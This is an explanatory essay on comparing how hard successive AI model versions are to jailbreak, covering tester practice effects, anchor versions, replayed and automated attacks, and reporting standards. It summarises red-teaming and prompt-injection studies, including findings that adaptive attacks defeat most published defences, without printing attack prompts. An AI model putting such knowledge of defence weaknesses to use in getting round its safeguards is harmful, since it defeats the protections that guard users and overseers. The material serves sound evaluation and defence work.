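Many players in public contests fail at the hardest tasks. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest in which about 98% of the 217 active players completed the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one. In Crucible, only 14 of the 311 people who tried one especially hard puzzle solved it. A random group of 20 such players would have about a 40% chance of including nobody who could solve it. If two versions were both as hard to break as this puzzle and each faced a separate group of 20, there would be about a 16% chance that neither would be broken.

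Using many newcomers does not necessarily make up for a lack of expertise. Ganguli and colleagues collected almost 39,000 attacks from their workers, but Anthropic's staff informally attacked the models and found successful types of attack that were missing from the data. If a group of testers fails to break a system, that may show only that the system resists people like them.

A developer can respond by training all testers to a set standard before assigning them to versions. As with training before a crossover, they should practise on a third system, for example until they can break it three times in a day.

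Training could also let the developer use smaller groups. If it halved the variation in ability from 0.8 to 0.4, the developer would need 31 testers per version instead of 77. But if only 34% of people reached the standard, the share who solved the last task in Bozdemir and colleagues' contest, the developer would have to train about 180 people to get the 62 it needed for two versions. It would also have to remove those who fell short of the standard before assigning anyone to a version, because removing people for failing against their assigned version would recreate the problem in Gandalf, where only winners continued.

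The standard can become easier to meet if the groups train months apart. Once somebody publishes an attack that works on the training system, or an AI tool can break it unaided, new recruits can pass with less skill than their predecessors. Meeting the same standard would then no longer show that the two groups were equally skilled.

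## What can be done when versions cannot be tested side by side?

A developer that used the attacks on version 1 to build version 2 can still compare the two versions fairly by keeping version 1 and retesting it alongside version 2. It can also recruit testers in stages, adjust the results statistically, or use attackers that do not learn. All four methods rest on assumptions that often fail in red-teaming.

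### Retesting an old version

An anchor version is an old version that the developer keeps unchanged and retests alongside each new one. Suppose testers need 40 minutes per break on version 1 in January. In June, the same testers attack both versions in random order and need 60 minutes per break on version 2 and 25 on version 1.

Attacks on version 1 took 40 minutes in January and 25 in June. Version 1 hadn't changed, so something else must have cut the time, such as practice, better tools or a more lenient judge. If the same things sped up attacks on version 2 by the same proportion, its June time of 60 minutes should be compared with version 1's June time, which gives a ratio of 60/25, or 2.4. Using version 1's January time instead gives 60/40, or 1.5.

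The 2.4 ratio does not use January's figure, which only shows how much conditions have changed since then. The extra testing also takes fairly little time, because testers break old versions quickly. In June, they would need 30 hours to find thirty breaks in version 2 and 12.5 hours to find thirty in version 1. If breaks occur at random, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 1.4 to 4.0.

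The anchored ratio is too high if testers remember version 1's weak points. Some of the drop from 40 minutes to 25 may come from reusing attacks that no longer work on version 2. If the testers would have needed 32 minutes on version 1 without those memories, the true ratio is 60/32, or about 1.9. If memory explains the whole drop, the naive ratio of 1.5 is correct.

Adding new testers reduces this problem. Suppose people who have attacked neither version join in June and need 38 minutes on version 1 and 72 on version 2, again a ratio of 1.9. The returning testers are 34% faster than these newcomers on version 1 but only 17% faster on version 2, which suggests that much of their advantage comes from knowing version 1.

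Giving the returning testers new goals, as in a crossover, also helps, though they can still reuse general ideas. The new goals may be harder than the old ones, but this doesn't matter if testers pursue them against both versions in June.

Neither remedy helps if the public has been using version 1 since January. People will have published attacks written for it, and newcomers can read them. Calendar drift then speeds up attacks on version 1 more than on version 2, and the ratio is again too high.

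Small errors can also build up if a developer always uses the previous version as the anchor. If each of four successive comparisons overstates the improvement by 10%, the total is overstated by 46%. Using the same anchor in every round avoids this, but testers get to know that version better each time.

The unchanged model in the 20-round experiment described earlier worked as an anchor. Wallace and colleagues started both groups of workers on the same model and ran them in parallel at the same time of day. Since the unchanged model did not become easier or harder to fool, calendar drift is unlikely to explain why workers fooled the retrained model less often. Because the groups were separate, no worker carried memories of one model over to the other.

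Gray Swan's competition could include an anchor in future rounds. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat it every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. If success rates fell from one quarter to the next, the models might be more robust, the scenarios harder or the participants weaker. Including the same old model in every round would help distinguish these explanations.

### Recruiting testers in stages

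If version 1 no longer runs, the developer can't use it as an anchor. But a developer that planned ahead may have recruited some new testers for every campaign, so that both novices and veterans attacked each version. In this invented example, the veterans are on their second campaign, so those who attacked version 1 had already attacked an older version.

| | Novices | Veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 40 minutes per break | 28 minutes per break |
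| Version 2 | 76 minutes per break | 53 minutes per break |

Veterans need 30% less time than novices on either version, which is the practice effect. Both groups take 1.9 times as long on version 2 as on version 1.

If everyone had attacked version 1 as a novice and version 2 as a veteran, the developer would have only the 40 and the 53. These fit a 1.9-fold improvement combined with a 30% gain from practice, but they fit a 1.3-fold improvement with no practice effect equally well.

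Research on child development has the same problem, because children get older and more practised with every test. *Multi-Level Multi-Growth Models* describes a simulation in which people improved only through practice. For a design where everyone followed the same schedule, the paper reports a correlation of 0.998 between age and practice. This made the variance of the estimates about 200 times as large as it would have been with no correlation, and the standard errors about 14 times as large.

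Researchers on ageing solve this by adding people of the same age who have never taken the tests. Sanderson-Cimino and colleagues used these replacement participants to estimate the practice effect, then subtracted it from their patients' scores. *Practice effects persist over two decades of cognitive testing* (Elman, Buchholz and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 1,608 men who took tests up to four times, about six years apart. At the second round, about six years after the first, returning men still did significantly better than comparable newcomers on 12 of 30 measures, by 0.14 to 0.34 standard deviations.

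The newcomers in that round had scored lower on an army test at about age 20, probably by chance. Without adjusting for this, Elman and colleagues would have mistaken some of the difference in ability for a practice effect. A developer could adjust for ability in a similar way by giving every tester the same short trial on a third system before their first campaign.

Testers who return may also have been better from the start. Suppose all the novices who attacked version 1 averaged 40 minutes per break, but those who later came back had averaged 34, or 15% less. If the returning testers now need 53 minutes on version 2 and newcomers need 76, the ratio of their times is 0.70, but practice accounts for a factor of only about 0.82 (0.70 / 0.85).

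A developer can't avoid this work by using a correction from someone else's campaign. The editorial *The importance of cognitive practice effects in aging neuroscience* warns against assuming that a practice effect will be the same size in another study, since the size varies with the test, the interval between tests and the people tested.

Staggered recruitment separates the effect of experience from that of version, but version is still confounded with date. Novices who attack version 2 in June may have better tools than novices had in January. The 1.9 in the table includes any such drift, which can be detected only with an anchor or another version tested on both dates.

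### Adjusting with a regression

A regression can combine all of these comparisons. A simple model is

log(time per break) = tester + version + b × log(1 + prior practice) + c × date + error

Here "tester" is a constant for each person's ability and "version" is a constant for each version's robustness. Prior practice could be measured as the number of breaks a tester has already made. If practice follows the power law with an exponent of 0.3, b is −0.3. The difference between two version constants, converted back from logarithms, is the ratio the developer wants. If some sessions end without a break, the developer needs a related model that handles censored times or uses breaks per hour.

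The model can't make up for missing comparisons. If testers attack version 1 only in January and version 2 only in June, the date term has to extrapolate from changes within each month to the five months between them. That extrapolation would not account for a powerful attack published in April, so the estimate for version 2 would wrongly include the attack's effect.

A less obvious problem is that a steady effect of experience cannot be estimated if everyone works at the same pace. A tester's months of experience then equal the current date minus their start date. The tester constants can absorb the start dates and the date term can absorb the rest, leaving nothing from which to estimate the effect. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021) proves a general form of this result for studies of how an event's effects develop over time. Statistical software may hide the problem by dropping an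 arbitrary term and reporting estimates anyway.

*Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models* (2026) discusses this problem for repeated surveys, where answering once can change how people answer later. If everyone in the data eventually experiences the event being studied, the analyst has to leave out two reference categories instead of the usual one. In red-teaming, this could mean assuming that testers are equally skilled after ten months and after twenty.

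The model above uses the logarithm of practice, which is a curve, so a regression can estimate b if testers start at different times. But the estimate depends entirely on that curvature, so it will be wrong if red-teamers actually improve at a steady rate or in jumps. Replacing each tester's constant with measured ability, as Elman and colleagues did, allows newcomers to be compared directly with returning testers, but only if the measure captures the relevant differences between them.

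### What clinical trials do with old control patients

Medical statisticians have studied a similar problem in platform trials, where several treatments share one control group and new treatments join over time. When a treatment joins late, some control patients, called non-concurrent controls, have already finished. Including them in the comparison saves money and means fewer new patients are needed, but standard care may have changed since they took part.

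If a trial includes only the control and the new treatment, and the analysis allows for a change over time, the earlier control patients add nothing to the estimated effect (Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues, 2021, *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*). For the same reason, January's 40 minutes dropped out of the anchored ratio.

Old controls become useful when another treatment runs in both periods. In red-teaming terms, suppose testers attack versions 1 and 2 in both January and June, and version 3 only in June. The developer can take January's result for version 1, adjust it by the change seen on version 2, and average it with June's result for version 1:

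June estimate for version 1 = (1 − ρ) × June result + ρ × (January result + change on version 2)

The results are average log times. The weight ρ depends on how much testing each version got in each month. If versions 1 and 2 got the same amount of testing in both months, ρ is 0.25 and the estimate for version 1 has 25% less variance than June's result alone. More testing in January would raise ρ, but not above 0.5 if the two versions got equal amounts within each month.

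This works only if time affects every version equally on the scale of the statistical model. That assumption would fail if testers remembered version 1's weak points better than version 2's. When Bofill Roig and colleagues simulated trials in which time trends differed between treatments, the false positive rate rose above 10% in some cases, when it should have been 2.5%.

The comparison also depends on whether practice effects are measured in success rates or in odds. Suppose practice doubles the success rate on both versions, from 40% to 80% on version 1 and from 20% to 40% on version 2. The odds of success then rise sixfold on version 1 but only 2.7-fold on version 2. A model that assumes practice multiplies the odds by the same factor on both versions would treat this uniform doubling as a difference between them.

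When samples are small, using old data may be worth some bias because it reduces random error. *Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls* (2024) reviews Bayesian methods that give old controls less weight the more they differ from new ones. If a red team measured 40 minutes on a version in January and 25 on the same version in June, such a method would give the January result little weight. Researchers are still comparing ways to model time, as Krotka, Posch and colleagues do in *Statistical Modeling to Adjust for Time Trends in Adaptive Platform Trials* (2025). However, most campaigns produce too few breaks for any model to test the assumption of equal trends well.

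### Replaying recorded attacks

Recorded attacks can't improve with practice. A developer can run the same set on both versions and compare how many work.

A developer that replays recorded attacks on a new version has to rerun them on the old version too. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from their competition and found that many failed even on the model they had originally broken, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. Suppose 60% of the attacks that broke version 1 would work on it again. If version 2 were identical, 60% would work on it too, but a developer that assumed all of them still worked on version 1 would report a large improvement.

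The result also depends on how the developer chose the attacks. In the same experiment, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Practice can't explain this gap. But the set included attacks selected because they had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none selected for beating Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the competition, so the gap probably exaggerates the improvement. Replay also changed the ranking of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest to break in the live competition, but the recorded attacks worked more often on Qwen3 VL and Nova 1 Premier.

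Training the new version on recorded attacks gives it a further advantage, since it may learn to recognise those attacks without becoming harder to break in other ways. Newer models can gain this advantage even from public attacks. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success generally fell for newer models. The paper attributes the trend to better safety training, but the developers of the newer models also had more time to learn about the older methods.

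Testing a defence on a fixed set of attacks can greatly understate how often adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence, will succeed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12. One defence, MetaSecAlign, trains a model on examples of attacks. Its developers reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on a fixed benchmark, but an adaptive search reached 96%.

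Training on attacks does not fully explain the gaps between results on fixed and adaptive attacks. The attack success rate against Spotlighting, which only marks which text the model should trust, rose from about 1% with fixed attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones. The strength of the adaptive attacker matters too. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), adaptive attacks succeeded at most 50% of the time against the defences that did best on fixed attacks, including MetaSecAlign, even though the 40 test cases were chosen for their vulnerability.

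A developer can make replay fairer by keeping some attacks out of training. The held-out attacks should use different ideas from the training attacks, because a model trained on one attack has effectively seen every near-copy of it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends telling developers the general type of failure but withholding the exact prompts, partly so that developers can't optimise against those prompts.

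Even attacks kept out of training stop being informative once a model blocks them all. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) replayed human attacks from Gray Swan's 2025 competition on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. None worked, so this set can't show whether GPT-5.6's successor is any better. GPT-5.6 blocked between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in harder, machine-written sets, depending on the set. OpenAI had kept these out of training too.

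### Using an automated attacker that stays the same

An automated attacker can adapt to each version during a test and then start the next test with no memory of it. This works only if the developer keeps the attacking model, tools, budget and instructions the same for every test. In simulations by Feffer and colleagues, short and long instructions both produced more successful attacks than medium-length ones, so even an edit for clarity could change the results.

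Upgrading an automated attacker between versions recreates the practice effect. *ASTRA* (2025) describes an automated red-teaming system that competed against AI coding assistants in successive tournaments. After its developers redesigned it, its success rate against one team rose from 22% to over 90%. Anyone using the system to track that team's progress would have seen what looked like a large drop in safety.

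Freezing an attacker is not always enough, as GPT-Red shows. OpenAI trained this attacker by having it compete against defending models. OpenAI ran it on successive models from GPT-5.3 onwards, in scenarios like those of Gray Swan's competition. The attacker was unchanged, so it didn't gain skill between tests. Its success rate fell with each model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6.

However, GPT-Red had trained against OpenAI's earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5, but not against GPT-5.6. This gave it an advantage against the old versions, much like that of human testers who remember version 1's weak points. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. Both differences in training favour GPT-5.6 in the comparison, so the decline may overstate how much harder the model is for other attackers to break. A fairer test would use an attacker that had not trained against either version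 and whose attacks had not been used to train either one.

Even frozen attackers' results vary from run to run. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), which analyses 400 automated attempts to break into a deliberately vulnerable target, recommends at least 30 runs for each pairing of attacker and target. Thirty runs are enough to detect only large differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 50% to 40%, a developer would need about 390 runs on each version. Technical faults can also look like changes in skill. In that study, overloaded servers cut short some of the runs that used Claude as the attacker, which lowered Claude's completion rate.

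People may also find attacks that the frozen attacker would miss. On a selected set of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human red-teamers collectively succeeded on every one. This compares one algorithm with the combined efforts of more than 500 competition participants, so it doesn't show that a typical person is better. But two versions that hold up equally well against an automated attacker could still differ against a human team.

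### What a report should state

Readers can't judge the effect of practice without knowing who tested each version and what they had done before. Meta's figures for Llama 2, for example, leave out how many testers returned for later rounds. A few details would make such comparisons much easier to check:

| Detail | What to report |
|---|---|
| Testers | A code for each person that stays the same in every round |
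| Experience | Hours spent and breaks made on each earlier version, and experience with other systems |
| Order | Which version each person attacked first, and how the developer decided |
| Dates | When each session took place, and when pay, instructions, tools or judges changed |
| Blinding | Whether testers and judges knew which version they were dealing with |

Existing checklists cover some of this. Feffer and colleagues recommend disclosing instructions and the thirteen dimensions they identified, including expertise, incentives and time limits. But their expertise category distinguishes groups such as crowdworkers and licensed professionals. Two teams of professionals could look identical on that measure even if one had already spent 200 hours on the previous version.

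Readers need to follow individual testers over time, which totals for each round don't let them do. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often can't correct a flawed comparison afterwards unless they logged the data in great detail. If the attacks are too dangerous to publish, a developer can withhold their text and still release the tester code, time, version and outcome for each attempt. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* recommends storing the full records securely and giving authorised auditors access to them.

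A report should also explain how the blinding worked. Dziemian and colleagues gave each model a different made-up name for each participant and listed the models alphabetically by those names, so which model appeared first was effectively random. To check whether testers could tell the versions apart, a developer could ask them at the end which one they thought they had attacked and publish their answers.

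## Should growing skill be removed from the comparison at all?

Whether to remove growing skill from the comparison depends on what the developer wants to know. If the question is whether version 2 is safe enough to release, testers should use all the skill they have. To find out whether the change in safeguards made the system safer, the developer has to test version 1 with people as skilled as those who test version 2.

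### Safe enough, or safer than before?

The main argument for using the most practised testers available is that real attackers learn too. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), an attacker who knows about a defence will probably tailor attacks to it. Nasr and colleagues think people are often the most effective attackers, because they adapt creatively and draw on their knowledge of the field. Davies expects attacks to keep getting more complex wherever there are dedicated adversaries. On this view, a developer that adjusts its results for practice makes its safeguards look better than they are.

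Those who would remove growing skill from the comparison rely on the earlier estimand argument that a fair comparison of two versions needs equally skilled testers, whether they are novices or experts.

Suppose a developer wants version 2 of its system to withstand 40 hours of work by its best testers. The developer randomly splits these testers into two equally skilled groups. One group takes an average of 2 hours per break on version 1, and the other takes 6 hours on version 2. Version 2 isn't safe enough, since 6 hours is far short of the 40-hour target. But breaking it takes three times as long as breaking version 1, so the developer should keep the change and add further safeguards.

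The answers could also be reversed. If testers needed an average of 100 hours to break each version, version 2 would meet the standard, but the change would have achieved nothing.

Now suppose the developer had sent everyone to version 1 first, and the practice had cut their time on version 2 from 6 hours to 4. The 4 hours is the better guide to what practised attackers can do. If approval required at least 5 hours, a developer that adjusted the result back up to 6 would wrongly approve version 2. But comparing 4 hours with the original 2 hours for version 1 gives a twofold improvement, when the true improvement is threefold.

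Real attackers also take their skills from version 1 to version 2, but they would have kept learning even if the developer had changed nothing. A realistic comparison would therefore test both versions with practised people, whereas the twofold figure compares practised people on version 2 with their less experienced selves on version 1. If practice also cut their time on version 1 by a third, they would now need 1 hour 20 minutes there, and the 4 hours they need on version 2 would still be three times as long.

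Checking whether a version is safe enough can take much less work than comparing it with the previous one. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red-teaming often serves as an "existence proof", meaning it shows that a system can fail but doesn't measure how often. One successful attack by one expert can be enough to show that a version isn't safe enough, but it can't show whether that version is better than the last.

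The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in both systems it compared, but finding one in the later system took about 40 times as long. In its press release, the government accordingly reported "huge strides" and acknowledged that every system remained vulnerable, two statements that are compatible.

OpenAI also collected evidence on both questions for GPT-6 Astra. It checked whether jailbreaks found in earlier testing still worked, and ran new tests with its latest automated attackers. The new tests help show how Astra holds up against stronger attacks. To measure Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI would have to run the same attackers on Sol.

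### Experts standing in for novices

Sometimes the attackers of concern are less skilled than the testers. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) consider a hypothetical AI assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm. Their safety case (a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptably low) concerns novices, whom they define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

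Red-teamers stand in for these novices. They try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many answers each person obtains in a given time. It then adds the time spent evading safeguards to the time the harmful project would take without them. If the project needs r answers, a novice can use Q answers a day, and evading the safeguards for all r requests takes E(r) days, the total is

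r/Q + E(r) days

The developer estimates how many people would persist for that long. The safety case deliberately uses red-teamers who are, on average, more skilled than novices, so that the real effort is probably greater than estimated.

The estimated delay from safeguards depends on the testers' experience. Suppose a project needs 90 answers and a novice can use three a day, so it would take 30 days without safeguards. If novices need 4 hours to get each answer past the safeguards, they spend another 45 eight-hour days, for a total of 75. If practised testers need only 1 hour per answer, the developer would estimate a total of about 41 days. If 30% of would-be attackers would persist for 41 days but only 10% for 75, using the practised testers' times would triple the estimated number who finish. These numbers are invented, but they show how a difference in testers' skill could determine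 whether the estimated risk exceeds the developer's limit.

Testers also differ from novices in the order of their requests. Clymer and colleagues let red-teamers attempt requests in any order, including easiest first, whereas real misusers would have to follow the order their project needed. Letting red-teamers choose therefore makes the estimate more cautious.

The safety case includes less cautious alternatives. The developer could assign requests in random order, but Clymer and colleagues warn that this would underestimate the risk if the random order were harder for testers than the order a real project requires. The developer could also follow the likely order of a real project, with different testers starting at different points so that together they cover every stage. Or it could divide the requests into categories and score testers on the category where they have obtained the fewest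 answers, which stops them from concentrating on easy requests.

Letting testers choose the order of requests also makes learning hard to see. Testers who begin with the easiest requests face harder ones as they gain experience. If each answer keeps taking an hour, their skill may be growing just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. Random order would remove this link between difficulty and experience, so it would be better for measuring practice effects even if it is worse for estimating novices' effort.

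Practice becomes a bigger problem because the developer is supposed to keep testing after release. Red-teamers will eventually face requests they have already fulfilled, as Clymer and colleagues point out, and will know what a correct answer looks like. Under the safety case, the developer also removes contractors who perform much worse than the others, to keep the rest motivated. Both effects make the team faster over time. The estimated risk could therefore rise and force the developer to act even if novices had become no more capable. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations can result in "crying wolf".

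But the developer shouldn't remove every change over time from this estimate. Novices can use newly published jailbreaks, so the safety case allows red-teamers to search the internet and even buy jailbreaks on black markets. Calendar drift of this kind increases the real risk, while the testers' private knowledge of the request set does so only if they share it.

Cautious estimates for each version also don't guarantee a fair comparison between them. Suppose novices would need 100 hours to evade version 1's safeguards and 200 to evade version 2's. A red team takes 80 hours on version 1 and then, after much practice, 80 on version 2. Both results are valid lower limits on the time novices would need, so the developer could correctly use either in a safety case. But comparing them would suggest that version 2 is no harder to evade, when it would take novices twice as long.

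It is also unclear how far novices lag behind practised testers. The AI Security Institute's experts took over seven hours to develop an attack on the later system, and the institute expected a novice to take far longer to develop a similar one. But the experts broke the earlier system with a published attack, which a novice might also have found quickly. The change from the earlier system to the later one could therefore have slowed novices by a factor of more than 40, at least until somebody published the new attack.

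Someone with no training in biology may still be good at getting answers from chatbots. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments access to several leading models from 2025. Of those with access, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty with the models' safeguards. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it counts people who never mentioned safeguards, and some questions came from general science tests that safeguards may not have been meant to block. Some participants had prompt engineering experience, and the researchers describe their volunteers as ranging from students to expert red-teamers.

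### When the benefit shrinks with experience

The examples so far assume that an intervention slows all attackers by the same factor. But some safeguards may work mainly because they are unfamiliar. Their benefit would shrink as attackers learn, so no single number would describe it, and the learning curve would be the result to report.

In this invented example, two equally skilled groups of newcomers each attack a different version. The Nth break takes 60 × N^(−0.3) minutes on version 1 and 180 × N^(−0.5) minutes on version 2. People learn faster on version 2, as its exponent's larger magnitude shows.

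| Break number | Version 1 | Version 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 minutes | 180 minutes | 3.0 |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 57 minutes | 1.9 |
| 100 | 15 minutes | 18 minutes | 1.2 |

If a campaign stopped after ten breaks per tester, version 2 would take 2.3 times as long to break on average. If it continued to a hundred, the average would be 1.6 times. Both averages would be correct, but neither would show that the benefit had almost disappeared by the end of the longer campaign. The comparison is fair in every row of the table because the testers have had the same amount of practice on their own version, but the ratio still changes as their skill grows.

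Attackers' learning can weaken one kind of protection much more than another. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) describes a guard for AI agents and an automated attacker that could refine its attacks over three rounds, with the same budget whether or not the guard was present. The guard cut the attack success rate only from 53.3% to 43.3% in a category covering the integrity of an agent's specification, but from 43.3% to 8.3% in one covering privacy and data flow. These figures measure the protection that remained after three rounds, so they can't show how quickly the attacker was wearing it down or whether more rounds would have helped the attacker further.

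The benefit can also grow with experience. Fixing a weak point that only experts can find, for example, does not slow beginners. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, tested models at two levels of attacking skill. It used the same attacks on every model: 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 combinations chosen by an experienced red-teamer. It defined an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one area, such as biology or cybersecurity.

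The expert's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in the newer Grok 4.5. But across all areas combined, the random attacks produced more universal jailbreaks in the newer version. Neither result alone would have shown a developer both the improvement in biology and the decline elsewhere.

The same study shows that even a comparison between skill levels depends on the measure. These are the shares of attacks that were universal:

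| | Random attacks | Expert's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 6.3% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.8% | 46% |

Random attacks succeeded 3.5 times as often against Grok as against Gemini, while the expert's attacks succeeded only 1.7 times as often. The odds ratios were almost the same, however, at 3.7 and 3.9. Time per break has no upper limit, but success rates can't exceed 100%, so the ratio of two rates tends to shrink when attacks become very successful. A developer should check for this effect before concluding that experience has eroded a safeguard.

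The two sets of attacks also gave similar results on where these models were weak, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten combinations of model and area. So the less skilled attacks worked nearly as well for finding weak areas. But both sets were fixed in advance, so the study compares two levels of skill without showing how people move from one to the other.

Neither set found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, although the AI Security Institute's experts found one in its cyber safeguards. The safeguards may have changed between the two tests, but experts who adapt their attacks can also succeed where a fixed list fails. This supports using the strongest testers to judge whether a model is safe enough.

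### Reporting results by experience

A developer could report time per break separately for testers with different amounts of experience, such as newcomers, people who have made ten breaks on that version, and people who have made a hundred. Readers worried about casual misuse could use the newcomers' times, and those worried about determined attackers could use the times of the most experienced testers.

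This would require much more data than a single average. If the time to each break varies randomly around its average, the developer needs only about 13 breaks per version for an 80% chance of detecting a threefold improvement. For the same chance of detecting that the improvement shrinks from 3.0 at the first break to 1.9 at the tenth, as in the example, it needs about 150 breaks at each of these two levels of experience on each version, or nearly 600 in total. Each person can make only one first break, so this would take about 150 newcomers per version. Grouping the first few breaks together would reduce that number but show the early part of the curve in less detail.

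Training veterans also takes a long time. With the learning curves in the example, one tester would need about 35 hours to make a hundred breaks on version 1 and 56 hours on version 2. Hiring experienced attackers is quicker, but they haven't yet learned how to beat the new safeguard, which is the knowledge that would erode its benefit.

A less demanding option is to report results at two skill levels with margins of error, without trying to prove that the levels differ. With 30 breaks per version at each level, a true ratio of 3.0 would have a 95% interval of roughly 1.8 to 5.0, and a true ratio of 1.2 would have one of roughly 0.7 to 2.0. That is enough to show that the safeguard slows newcomers and to warn readers that it may do little against veterans.

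Even two skill levels may be too many for systems that testers almost never break. Anthropic's production classifiers had one serious break in about 1,736 hours of testing. Split equally among three levels, that would be about 580 hours each. If testers at one level found no breaks, that would rule out only a true average below about 190 hours per break. A developer deciding whether to release such a system would learn more by giving nearly all the hours to its most skilled testers, since newcomers would probably find nothing.
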